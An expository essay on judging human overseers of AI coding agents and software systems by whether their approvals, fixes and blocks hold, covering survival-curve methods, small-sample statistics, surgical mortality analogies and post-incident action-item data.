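# Judging Human Overseers by Whether Their Decisions Hold

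## What does it mean for an overseer's decision to hold?

Much risky work goes through an overseer, a person with the task and authority to check a system or other people's work and to intervene. Engineers review software before it goes live, radiologists clear scans as normal, and safety managers order changes after an accident. Employers and regulators usually judge overseers by their qualifications or by their sign-off, the record that they reviewed something and accepted it. Another way to judge them is by what happens afterwards. If an overseer approves a change that breaks a month later, or orders a repair and the same failure comes back, that counts against the decision. Durability is the degree to which an overseer's interventions hold over a stated period.

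Suppose an engineer at an online shop oversees an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits software largely on its own. The engineer reads each change the agent proposes and decides whether to merge it into the shop's software. The engineer also approves the fix when the site goes down.

This job is becoming harder to do well. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that each developer now proposes at least 25% more changes than before AI coding tools arrived, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation has clear, consistently applied review standards. A vendor of AI code review sponsored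 the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. Still, if most reviewers doubt how well they understand the changes they approve, their approval is weak evidence about the code.

### Approvals, fixes and blocks

The engineer's interventions are of three kinds, and a different later event would show each to have been wrong.

Suppose the agent rewrites the code that retries failed card payments, and the engineer merges it. The event that would count against this approval is an escaped failure, which is a failure that appears after approval and that the review could have caught. For example, customers might start paying twice because the new code never checks whether the first attempt went through, a gap that a careful reader could have seen. Payment failures would not count against the approval if they happened because the card network changed its message format without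 notice, since no review of the agent's code would have prevented them.

A fix is a change that the overseer orders or accepts after a failure, to stop it from happening again. Hospitals and industry call it a corrective action. After the double charges, the engineer signs off on a check that compares each payment with the last one. Recurrence, the return of a failure that a stated rule counts as the same one, would show this fix to be wrong. If double charges later turn up in subscription renewals, a rule based on symptoms would count that as a recurrence, but a rule based on causes might not, because the new charges could have a different cause.

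An overseer blocks something by refusing, stopping or overriding it. For example, the engineer rejects the agent's proposal to move the shop to a newer version of its database. That was a mistake if the upgrade would have run well and done some good, but nobody can find out unless someone later allows the upgrade or tries it elsewhere. This distorts any count of an overseer's mistakes, because mistaken blocks can go undetected.

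In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe intervention as correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, or retraining or redesigning a system. Most of these fit the division above. Halting a process or overriding an output is a block, and retraining a system after it has failed is a fix. Flagging and escalating pass the matter to someone else, who can then approve, fix or block it. Their list omits approval because they have in mind a system that keeps running unless a person steps in. At the online shop, nothing goes live until the engineer agrees, so approval affects what happens as much as a block does.

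### Credentials, sign-off and durability

Medicine faced the problem of judging skilled people long before software did, and its vocabulary carries over well. In a 1966 paper, later reprinted as Donabedian (2005), *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, the physician Avedis Donabedian distinguished three things an assessor can look at: structure, process and outcome. According to AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of a US health agency, his approach has since become the paradigm for measuring quality in health care.

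Structure means the setting in which care takes place: the facilities, equipment, administration and staff qualifications. An overseer's credentials belong here. They are easy to check, and an employer can check them before the overseer has made any decisions, which isn't possible with outcome measures. But relying on them assumes that good work follows from good conditions, and Donabedian warned that the link from structure to process or outcome is often not well established. Fifteen years of experience may make the engineer better at spotting a faulty payment retry, but an employer can't tell whether it has from the number of years alone.

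Process is the work itself. In medicine, an assessor asks whether the doctor gathered the right information, justified the diagnosis and operated competently. An assessor of an engineer would ask whether the review covered the risky parts of the change and whether anyone ran the tests. Sign-off is weak evidence of process because it records only that a review took place. Chris Woodruff, a software architect, argues in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026) that a developer who approves a 300-line change after ten minutes has only clicked a button. The sign-off would look the same after two hours of close reading.

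Donabedian saw the same difficulty in medical records, where an assessor may end up rating the paperwork instead of the care. He cites an investigator who had competent judges re-examine the evidence behind one hospital's diagnostic reports. The hospital's pathologist had reported uterine hyperplasia, a thickening of the womb lining, in 60 to 65% of the tissue samples from one common procedure. The true figure was 5 to 8%. Records still have some value, though. In another study he describes, hospitals with many faults that might have been only poor record-keeping also tended to have many that could only have been poor care.

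*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives several examples of hollow sign-off in public administration, where officials approve automated decisions without really checking them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a computer compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally required to validate the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The evidence is harder to interpret for Viogén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time, which could mean that attentive officers were using a good tool or that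 officers had stopped checking. To find out which, an auditor would have to follow up the cases, especially the 5% in which officers departed from the recommendation.

Whether a decision holds is a measure of outcome. In medicine, the outcomes are recovery, restored function and survival. Donabedian spent longer on the limits of outcomes than on their merits, though he still concluded that they remain the "ultimate validators" of care. Many things besides the care affect them. They can take years or even decades to appear, so they are missing when the assessor needs them. They also mix up what medicine can achieve with how well a particular doctor applied it. Software review has a similar problem when no available test would have exposed a defect, since the software has failed but the review hardly has. A bad outcome also does not show where the fault lies. In a later article, quoted on the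 blog Healthcare Economist, Donabedian pointed out that nobody can tell precisely what went wrong without examining the process that came before.

So an assessor choosing an engineer for next month must rely mostly on credentials, and one investigating why payments failed has to reconstruct the review. Durability is useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether credentials and sign-offs are associated with decisions that last.

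Organisations often respond to failure by adding structure and process. After a run of outages at Amazon's online shop, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. But Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, that only one of the incidents it discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Whether or not the rule existed, it is a natural response, and it combines a credential (seniority) with a signature. To learn whether such a rule works, an organisation would still have to compare how often the changes failed before and after adopting it.

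### How recent work defines effective oversight

Recent definitions of good oversight tend to focus on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues judge how effective human oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harms from the system's operation. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person overrides the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, so that oversight also reduces the risks introduced by human intervention. By the synergy standard, an engineer who keeps blocking sound changes is doing the job badly, even if nothing ever breaks. Gaube and colleagues also warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control.

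Their framework grew out of a week-long seminar in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists three sorts of metric: how effective monitoring and interventions are, how well they follow protocol, and how the system performs in the long term. A working group on evaluation proposed more detailed measures, including the overseer's knowledge, motivation and mental workload, and the AI system's performance with and without oversight. For interventions, the group suggested measuring effectiveness and efficiency, and gave time to resolution, coverage of delegation and alignment with protocols as examples. An engineer could score well on all three even if the problem came back a week after the fix.

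In a talk at the seminar, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz defined effective oversight by the overseer's situation rather than by outcomes. Under their definition, an overseer needs enough control over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. These are conditions for good oversight, much as trained staff and working equipment are conditions for good care. According to a legal scholar's summary for the seminar, the EU's AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

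The EDPS uses both approaches but keeps them separate. It distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, which improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, from "effective" oversight, which has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Its requirements for effective oversight are the conditions that Sterz and her co-authors proposed.

Durability measures less than any of these definitions require. Showing that oversight reduced harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the overseer, which is seldom possible. Measuring durability requires only a list of interventions and a record of what became of them. Durability can also be traced to particular decisions, and so to the person who made them, whereas a reduction in harm results from a whole arrangement of people, tools and rules. However, a decision can hold without having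 done any good.

### Holding is not the same as being right

The engineer's refusal of the database upgrade may stand for ever, even if it was a mistake, because nobody proposes the upgrade again and the shop runs only a little slower than it could. The payment fix could also appear to hold even if it was poor. The shop might stop taking cards two months later, which would prevent any more double charges. Or the double charges might continue in amounts so small that no customer notices.

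In each case, nothing has tested the decision. A decision that has held is good evidence of the overseer's judgment only if it faced conditions under which a bad decision would have failed.

A large outage at Microsoft in November 2026 shows how long that can take. In July the company had updated the gateway servers that carry traffic for Microsoft 365, its email and office software. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the update passed its load tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. A defect in the update made processes on a server queue for the same internal resource until the machine froze. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but the load tests had concentrated on weaker hardware with fewer.

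Microsoft's own report (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed the defect on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Without the defect, this combination would have been within normal operating limits. According to Constantin, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point, which came within two hours.

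Anyone who checked the approval after ninety days would have recorded that it held. The delay also made the change harder to undo. A Microsoft executive explained that the usual tools for reversing a bad change were of little use after months, so engineers had to write a new update. A measure that simply rewarded each extra day before failure would therefore rate this approval above one that failed on the first afternoon, when a quick reversal was still possible. Woodruff adds that the July update was itself a fix. If so, the same work could count both as a fix that held, provided the original problem stayed away, and as an approval that failed.

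The delay can be much longer than three months. When iTnews covered the outage in *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, it also carried a headline about an 11-year-old bug that could crash the Linux operating system.

Some decisions hold as intended and are still wrong for the people they affect. In an example from Donabedian, doctors considered it good practice to fix a congenitally dislocated hip in a set position, but this could cripple Navajo patients who spent much of their time on the floor or in the saddle. Because the hip stayed where the surgeon had put it, the harm would not have shown up in a count of failed repairs.

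A sound decision can also fail to hold. An engineer may approve a stopgap knowing that it will last a week, because the team needs a week to build something better. The decision was still sound if the stopgap fails on the eighth day. Donabedian also allowed for this. If an assessor is judging a doctor's reasoning, the doctor may have performed well even though the laboratory supplied false results. Whoever approved Microsoft's July update because its load tests were clean might have a similar defence, depending on whether they knew, or should have asked, which machines the tests had used.

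## How can holding be measured?

To measure how often an engineer's decisions hold, an assessor first has to decide what counts as one decision, which later failures count against it, when the follow-up period starts, how long it lasts, and how to treat decisions whose outcomes can no longer be tracked. Two assessors can make different but reasonable choices and get different figures from the same records. It is best to write the choices down before looking at any results, because an assessor who has seen the results can easily drift towards choices that flatter a colleague.

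### What to count, and for how long

The unit of counting could be a line of code, a merged change or a whole incident. One decision is usually the best unit for judging a person, since decisions are what the person made. Smaller units let a few large decisions dominate the result. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, a study of how long code from AI agents lasts, give an invented example. One change adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, while 99 other changes add ten lines each that nobody touches again. In this example, 91% of the lines were soon modified, but only 1% of the changes were.

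Sometimes several changes have to be measured as one unit. After an outage, an engineer might accept five changes that are supposed to work together. If the outage returns, they count as one failed fix, not five.

For fixes, the assessor also needs a rule for what counts as the same failure. A broad rule, based on symptoms, counts new problems against the engineer when they only look like old ones. A narrow rule, based on causes, misses some real recurrences, and if it is narrow enough, a company can claim that no incident ever repeats. For approvals, the assessor needs a rule for which failures a review could have caught. The assessor can test either rule by having two people classify the same cases and checking how often they agree. If they often disagree, an apparent difference between two overseers may come from a difference between the people who classified their failures.

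The clock should normally start when a decision takes effect, rather than when the overseer signs or the change is merged. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that repairs broken tracing records on a large short-video platform. The median delay between merging a repair and the next deployment of the affected service was 6.6 days. An assessor who started the clock at the merge and watched for a week would have seen a typical repair run for only about ten hours.

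The follow-up window is the period after a decision in which failures count. It has to be long enough for slow failures to appear, and Microsoft's dormant July bug took more than three months. But a long window delays the verdict. With a one-year window, nobody can judge an engineer on decisions from the past year. A reasonable compromise is to report results at several fixed points, such as 30, 90 and 365 days. An assessor shouldn't compare one engineer's two-year-old fixes with another's two-month-old fixes, because the newer ones have had less time to fail.

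Finally, some cases leave observation early, for example when a team retires a service or someone switches off the monitoring. Statisticians treat such a case as censored, meaning that the fix held until the last observation and what happened later is unknown. Counting these cases as successes would overstate the overseer's record, and dropping them would discard the evidence that the fixes held for a while. Treating them as censored works only if leaving observation is unrelated to how likely the fix was to fail. If teams tend to retire the services that keep breaking, the method will make fixes look more durable than they are.

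### From counts to a survival curve

The simplest measure for fixes is the recurrence proportion, which is the share of followed fixes whose failure returned within the window. The equivalent for approvals is the escaped-failure rate, which is the share of followed approvals with at least one escaped failure within the window. If an engineer merges 100 changes and, within 90 days, three of them cause failures that the review could have caught, the 90-day escaped-failure rate is 3%.

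Neither measure distinguishes a fix that failed on the second day from one that failed on the eightieth. Time to recurrence does, because it counts the days from the start of the clock until the failure first returns. But averaging these times can be misleading. If two fixes out of ten fail, after 20 and 60 days, the average of 40 days leaves out the eight that did best.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses all ten. It gives the share of fixes still holding after a given time, and it lets each fix count for as long as someone was watching it. At each time when a failure occurs, the assessor takes the number of failures, d, and the number of fixes that were still holding and under observation just before, n. The estimated share still holding at time t is the product of these fractions for every failure time up to t:

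S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Suppose an engineer accepts ten fixes. One fails on day 20, two leave observation on day 40 because the shop retires the services they were in, and one fails on day 60. On day 20, one of the ten fixes under observation fails, so the first fraction is 9/10. After the two departures, seven fixes remain under observation. One of those seven fails on day 60, so the second fraction is 6/7. The estimate is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%.

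A naive count gives two failures in ten, so 80% held, but this assumes that both missing fixes held to the end. Dropping them gives six out of eight, or 75%, but ignores the 40 days they did hold. The three figures are close here because only two fixes went missing, but they can diverge when many do. With so few fixes, none of the figures is precise. A standard 95% confidence interval around the 77% runs from about 34% to 94%.

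Researchers often compare two overseers over the whole period using a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which decisions that have held so far fail at a given moment. If two in 1,000 of one engineer's surviving fixes fail on a typical day, and one in 1,000 of another's do, the hazard ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A single ratio averages over time, so it can hide that one engineer's fixes fail more often at first and less often later. For this reason, it helps to look at the curves too.

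Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, used these methods on code from 182 software projects, and their results depended on how they defined failure. They followed each new line until someone changed or deleted it. The hazard ratio for lines from AI agents compared with human lines was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so they found no clear difference. When they counted only changes that corrected something, such as bug fixes, the ratio rose to 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12).

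The raw counts showed the opposite. By the end of the study, 75.8% of agent lines were untouched, compared with 65.6% of human lines. One likely reason is that the agent lines were newer on average. Another is that the hazard ratio compared code within the same project, while the raw counts pooled all the projects.

Xia and Miller also had to account for lines deleted for other reasons, such as to make way for a new feature. Once a line is deleted, a bug fix can no longer change it. The deletion is a competing event, which differs from censoring because the failure has become impossible rather than unseen. If the online shop stops taking cards, the double charges can't return. Treating this as censoring would estimate how well the fix would have held if the shop had kept taking cards. To estimate how many failures actually happen, researchers use a cumulative incidence curve, which keeps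 such cases in the total. On this measure, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines after 180 days.

### A durability rule in practice

Dang and colleagues give an unusually complete rule for deciding whether a repair held. On their platform, thousands of small programs pass work to one another, and each request carries a label that lets engineers trace it. Some handoffs lose the label, which breaks the record of what happened, but ordinary tests still pass because the request succeeds. An AI agent finds the faulty handoff and proposes a change for review by the engineers who own the code.

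Dang and colleagues followed 240 repaired calls (connections from one program to a function in another) in 16 services. They ignored the first seven days after deployment, while the new version rolled out. They then counted a recurrence only if monitoring reported the break on two consecutive observed days. They counted a repair as holding only if the call was still visible in the last seven days of the window, and left out calls that had disappeared by then without a recurrence.

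At 30 days, they had left out four calls, and the break had returned in 15 of the other 236, or 6.4%. By 60 days, they had left out 56 calls in total. There were no further recurrences, but the proportion rose to 15 of 184, or 8.2%, because fewer calls were counted.

This rise comes from the rule, not from the repairs. The rule drops calls that held and then disappeared but keeps calls that failed and then disappeared, so the denominator loses only successes. A Kaplan-Meier estimate would have stayed at about 6%, because all 15 failures happened in the first 30 days, when nearly every call was still under observation. Even so, requiring the call to be visible at the end is sensible, because it means the repaired code was still running and a bad repair had a chance to fail.

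The grace period and the two-day confirmation suit a fault that does little harm on any one day and a monitoring signal that sometimes flickers. They would suit the online shop badly, because it would want to count any day when customers paid twice, even if that was the third day after a fix or a single day in the second month.

The rule for what counts as the same failure made an even larger difference. All 15 recurrences involved work that no user request had started, such as periodic tasks. Dang and colleagues separately reported the calls that continued a user's request, where the repair was supposed to keep the label attached. Among those, no failures recurred in 82 calls at 30 days or 78 at 60 days. The recurrence rate is therefore 6% or 0%, depending on whether the count includes work that no request had started. There are good reasons to separate that work, but an assessor judging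 a person would want to decide this in advance.

The true recurrence rate can be above zero even with zero recurrences in 82 calls. If the true rate is p and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing no recurrences in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound for the true rate, which they call the rule of three. The bound is 3.7% for 82 calls and 3.8% for 78.

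The calls may not be independent, though. They come from at most 16 services, and calls in one service can share a cause, a repair and a deployment. In the extreme case where each service holds or fails as a whole, there are at most 16 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 17%.

The count also leaves out repairs that never worked, because Dang and colleagues selected the 240 calls from those where production records already showed that the break was gone. This is a fair way to study whether working repairs keep working. When the system ran in batches without an engineer supervising each repair, 88 of the 280 deployed cases with a recorded result were still broken. To judge the people who approve repairs, an assessor would need to start from every approval, including the ones that failed at once.

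### What small numbers allow

Few overseers make 240 comparable decisions in a year. Suppose the online shop's two engineers have each accepted 40 fixes. Four of the fixes the first engineer accepted failed, and none of the second's did. With so few decisions, this difference doesn't establish that the second engineer has better judgment.

But if four recurrences fell at random among the 80 fixes, all four would land on the same engineer about 12% of the time. This is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, and is well above the usual 5% threshold. The second engineer's true recurrence rate could be as high as 7.5% by the rule of three, and the first engineer's could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%, so the two could easily be equally good.

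Even larger samples can be too small to detect realistic differences between engineers. Suppose one engineer's fixes fail 10% of the time and another's 5%. An assessor would need about 435 fixes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance threshold. An engineer who accepts one fix a week would take more than eight years to reach that number.

This problem arose in surgery when England's National Health Service began to publish death rates for individual surgeons in 2013. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) reports a study led by the statistician Kate Walker. Heart surgeons did around 100 operations a year, but bowel cancer surgeons typically did about ten. The typical bowel cancer surgeon would have had to do ten times as many for death rates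 to identify even 60% of the truly poor performers.

Pooling several years of data helped only some specialties. With three years of data, about three-quarters of surgeons did enough heart or hip fracture operations, but only 17% did enough bowel cancer operations. Five years of data raised this to about a third. However, a surgeon's skill and practice can change over the pooled years, as the medical news site Healio (2013) noted in its coverage of the study. Similarly, if an assessor pools five years of an engineer's fixes, the engineer may have learned a great deal or moved to a different job since the early ones.

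Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, reached a similar conclusion from the published figures. The median surgeon had done 55 colon cancer operations over three years, and about 3% of patients died within 90 days. Only about 20% of surgeons whose true death rate was three times that would have stood out. Detecting 90% of them would take more than 200 operations per surgeon. For thyroid surgery, where deaths are much rarer, a whole career would probably be too short to reveal a surgeon with five times the average death rate.

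It is therefore unsurprising that all but one of the surgeons were rated acceptable in the published figures. Harrison and colleagues warn that a result within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. An unremarkable record is likewise not reliable evidence that an overseer performs acceptably.

A perfect record can be even less informative. MDedge, another medical news site, reported research on hospitals that had recorded no deaths for a particular operation. These hospitals had done fewer operations than the others, and their later death rates were mostly similar. For pancreatic cancer surgery, their later rate was higher, at 11.2% against 8.7% at the other hospitals. An average hospital that does few enough operations will often record no deaths, so patients who chose a hospital for its perfect record would have gained nothing.

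Comparing many people at once also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an assessor flags anyone whose record is so bad that a typical overseer would have only a 2.5% chance of producing it. In a group of 20 typical overseers, there is about a 40% chance of flagging at least one by mistake. A stricter limit reduces these false alarms, but more poor performers go unflagged. The review *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* considered a limit with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In one of its examples, a surgeon doing 50 operations a year would cross that limit only with a death rate more than five times the average.

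One partial remedy is to pull each person's figure towards the group average, more strongly when the person has fewer cases. Statisticians call this shrinkage or reliability adjustment. Suppose the average recurrence rate is 5%, and the assessor gives that average the weight of 60 extra fixes. The engineer with four recurrences in 40 then moves from 10% to 7%, and the engineer with none moves from 0% to 3%. The right weight depends on how much engineers really differ, which the assessor must estimate from the whole group. Shrinkage makes rankings less erratic, but it can't make up for missing data, so an engineer with five fixes will look average almost regardless of whether those fixes held.

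Other remedies change what the assessor measures. Harrison and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes that are common and meaningful, and suggest analysing rare ones mainly by hospital. They also recommend continuous monitoring, in which a chart updated after each operation compares actual with expected deaths. This can reveal a decline sooner than a report every three years, but it triggers more reviews of surgeons who are doing fine. For software, an assessor could judge individuals on failed changes of every severity, which are fairly common, and judge only the team on major outages.

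### When the choices decide the verdict

Larger samples still require careful choices about measurement. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) studied hundreds of thousands of lines of code and found that the verdict on one AI agent could depend on how they measured survival.

Rahman and colleagues were trying to explain why studies disagree about how well agents' code holds up compared with human code. Popescu and colleagues found that human code lasts longer than code from every agent they examined. Kraishan found that developers return to some agents' code less often than to human code, and to other agents' code about as often. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' changes are more likely than human changes to need a follow-up fix within 30 days. Xia and Miller found no clear overall difference. Rahman and colleagues' own earlier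 study found that agent code lasts longer than human code when each pull request (a set of changes submitted for review) counts once, but not when each line does.

One study ran 88 analyses on 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects. The analyses differed in how they followed lines, what they counted and what they compared. Half concerned four agents, mainly GitHub Copilot, that developers supervise to varying degrees. The other half concerned Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks.

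For the supervised agents, the choices mostly affected the size of the difference. Their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses, showed no significant difference in 19, and lasted a shorter time in one. For Devin, the result depended most on how the analysis handled uncertainty. The table gives the results of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code across all projects.

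| What the analysis assumed | Devin's code lasted longer | No clear difference | Devin's code changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Lines in one pull request can change together | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Lines in one project can change together | 1 | 18 | 3 |

The last assumption is the most realistic, because a single edit can change hundreds of lines in the same project. Treating lines as independent made the confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow. With all lines counted equally, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, with an interval of 0.88 to 0.91 if lines are independent and 0.43 to 1.89 under the last assumption. Rahman and colleagues also randomly relabeled pull requests as Devin's or humans'. The relabeled data gave three or more "sooner" verdicts often enough that the three in the real data could easily be due to chance.

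Devin's hazard ratio also depended on the unit of analysis. It was 0.90 when each line counted once, 1.19 when each pull request did, and 1.56 when each continuous block of added lines did. A single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and hardly anyone modified them afterwards. Requiring at least eight months of follow-up raised the line-based figure from 0.90 to 1.70 because it excluded 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the one with 41.7% of the lines. The remaining pull requests gave almost the same figure when followed for only five months.

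Rahman and colleagues then ran approximate versions of the five published designs on their own data. In several cases they found the same pattern as the original study, but a single change to the analysis often changed the result. For example, people later modified 51.7% of Devin's pull requests and 46.0% of human ones, but within the 31 projects that contained both, the human rate was higher. Xia and Miller's finding about corrections depended on how the analysis identified them. The hazard ratio was 0.68 when keywords in the commit messages took priority and 1.37 when language models did the classifying, and neither was statistically significant.

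The direction of the result for the supervised agents was stable under nearly every choice, so durability isn't arbitrary. The result for Devin was fragile because a few pull requests contained most of the lines and only 31 projects allowed a direct comparison. A single overseer's record is likely to be fragile for the same reasons.

### Which of these checks work for overseers

Most of the checks carry over with little change. An assessor should compare overseers who work on the same system, or at least compare them within each system before combining the results. Otherwise an engineer who reviews a fragile payment service will look worse than one who reviews a stable help page. Comparing within a system removes only some of the differences in difficulty, so the assessor has to use risk adjustment for the rest.

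The assessor also has to allow for failures that share a cause. If an engineer made an average of m fixes per service, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two fixes in the same service, then n fixes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. For example, 40 fixes spread over four services, with a correlation of 0.5, carry about as much information as seven independent fixes, so even the modest conclusions that 40 independent fixes would support would be too strong.

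Shuffling is especially useful with small numbers because it needs few assumptions. The assessor randomly reassigns the engineers' names among the decisions made on each service many times, and counts how often the gap between the engineers is at least as large as the real one. If it often is, the real gap is weak evidence that the engineers differ. Where one bad deployment can undo several fixes, the assessor should shuffle related fixes as a group.

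Recorded failures need checking by hand. Rahman and colleagues found that a common method of tracking code, which follows a line by its position in the file, was right in only 35.9% of the cases where it reported a modification. Human records can also mislead. Dang and colleagues describe a case where a service owner reversed a release because the reported response time had risen by about 300%. An upgraded library had started recording its own periodic tasks as user requests, and users' waits had not increased. Counting every reversal as an escaped failure would have meant blaming whoever approved the release.

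An assessor who searches an engineer's record for a bad month will usually find one, so any surprising pattern should also be tested on fresh cases. Rahman and colleagues noticed that Devin's code seemed to change sooner in the first week after merging (hazard ratio 1.72, p = 0.007), but they had chosen that week after looking at the curves. When they repeatedly split the projects in half, chose the window on one half and tested it on the other, the effect did not appear in any of the five attempts.

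An assessor who finds no significant difference should report the smallest difference the data could have revealed. In their comparison within projects, Rahman and colleagues could have detected a difference only if Devin's hazard had been less than about a third of the human hazard or more than three times as high, so they could have missed quite a large difference. Publishing the result under several reasonable sets of choices also helps readers see whether it depends on any of them.

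The outcome that Rahman and colleagues measure can't be used unchanged to judge reviewers. They count any modification, and they stress that a modification need not mean that anything was wrong. Developers also change code to add features or tidy it up. After correcting for classification errors, they estimate that about one in four of the commits that modified the code fixed a defect, so an assessor who counted every later edit against reviewers would mostly be counting ordinary development. Rahman and colleagues also compare the code by who wrote it, not by who approved it.

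## Do fixes hold after software incidents?

When the online shop goes down, the engineer first has to get it running again. This step, called mitigation, often leaves the cause in place. The engineer may restart a server, send traffic elsewhere, or roll back to the previous version of the software. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), Chen, Yan and colleagues found that code bugs caused 21.5% of serious incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, but only 7.6% of the remedies were code changes. Engineers under time pressure preferred quicker measures such as rollbacks. They may have repaired many of the bugs after restoring the service.

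To prevent the next outage, teams usually start by writing a review, often called a postmortem, that explains what happened and lists action items, the changes they intend to make. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) describes how Google does this. Some items deal with the incident itself, for example by restoring lost data. The others are meant to detect, soften or prevent the next one. Google ranks each item by the risk that the incident will return if nobody does the work, and it requires at least one item from the top two ranks for any outage that users noticed.

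An assessor has to distinguish these purposes. After the double charges, the engineer might accept three items: an alert when a customer pays twice, an automatic refund, and a check that stops the second payment. If double charges return, the check has failed, but the alert and the refund may still have worked.

### Closing an item and preventing a failure

Someone eventually marks each item as closed, but this sign-off is weak evidence of prevention. The team may have closed the item without doing the work. Lunney and colleagues recommend this for items that a team will never have time for, because they distract from the ones that still matter. This is sensible, but it means that a high closure rate can include a lot of abandoned work. Engineers may also have written the change without putting it into service, or put it into service without solving the problem.

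The best public data come from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia and publishes its incident reports. In *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, Pope and Sillito (2026) collected 1,362 action items from 477 reports written between 2015 and 2024. About 30% of the items had no link to a task or a code change, so the reports don't show whether anyone acted on them. Pope and Sillito also followed 810 tasks that the reports linked to. Engineers had completed 72.6% of these tasks and closed 83.5%. The closed tasks include some that engineers declined, judged invalid or dropped as duplicates, although someone may have done the duplicated work under another task.

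Some lessons never become action items. In an early sample of incident reports, *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024) found that 21 of 50 lessons came with no action.

Post-incident work was also slow. Closed post-incident tasks at Wikimedia had been open for a median of 68 days, compared with 29 days for other tasks, and a quarter had been open for more than 447 days. Engineers had sometimes finished the urgent part and left the rest, or forgotten the task. By contrast, *Accountability*, a guide from the incident-response software vendor PagerDuty, sets a 15-day limit for high-priority items after the most serious incidents. Another vendor, incident.io, examined 14,000 of its customers' follow-ups in *Where does the time go after you resolve an incident?* and found a median of seven days. Customers who pay for a tool to track follow-ups may be unusually diligent, and the article gives no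 figure for follow-ups that nobody finished. Wikimedia's median also leaves out tasks that were still open, so both medians make the work look faster than it was.

If an outage recurs during those weeks, the fix hasn't failed, because it isn't in place yet. The delay may still be someone's fault, but an assessor should record that separately.

There is little evidence on whether completing action items makes incidents less likely to recur. Pope and Sillito followed each change only until it entered the shared code, so they couldn't tell whether it reached the running site or whether it worked. Simply comparing completed items with neglected ones would also mislead. Wikimedia's engineers completed 88% of high-priority tasks and 43% of low-priority ones, so if they gave high priority to the failures most likely to return, completed items could be followed by more recurrences than neglected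 ones, even if every fix helped. A fairer test would compare how often the same kind of failure occurred before and after its fix went into service. Even that would overstate the fix's effect if the team acted only after an unlucky run of failures, since the rate would probably have fallen anyway.

The evidence is mostly individual cases. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an outage that began when engineers reran a tool for retiring servers. The tool had already processed those servers, so its list was empty. Because of a bug, the software treated an empty list as every server of that type, and within minutes it had erased their disks worldwide. Engineers spent several weeks auditing the automation and adding checks. Three years later, a similar incident took a number of these servers out of service, but Google reports that the earlier fixes had greatly reduced its extent and speed.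 Counting recurrences would classify those fixes as a failure, even though they probably prevented most of the damage.

Many companies would have no record of whether their fixes held. J. Paul Reed, an engineer at Netflix, collected incident review templates from across the industry and described them in ACM Queue in 2019. The most common type often serves to record that the organisation "did something" about an incident, rather than whether that action worked.

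### How often fixes are faulty

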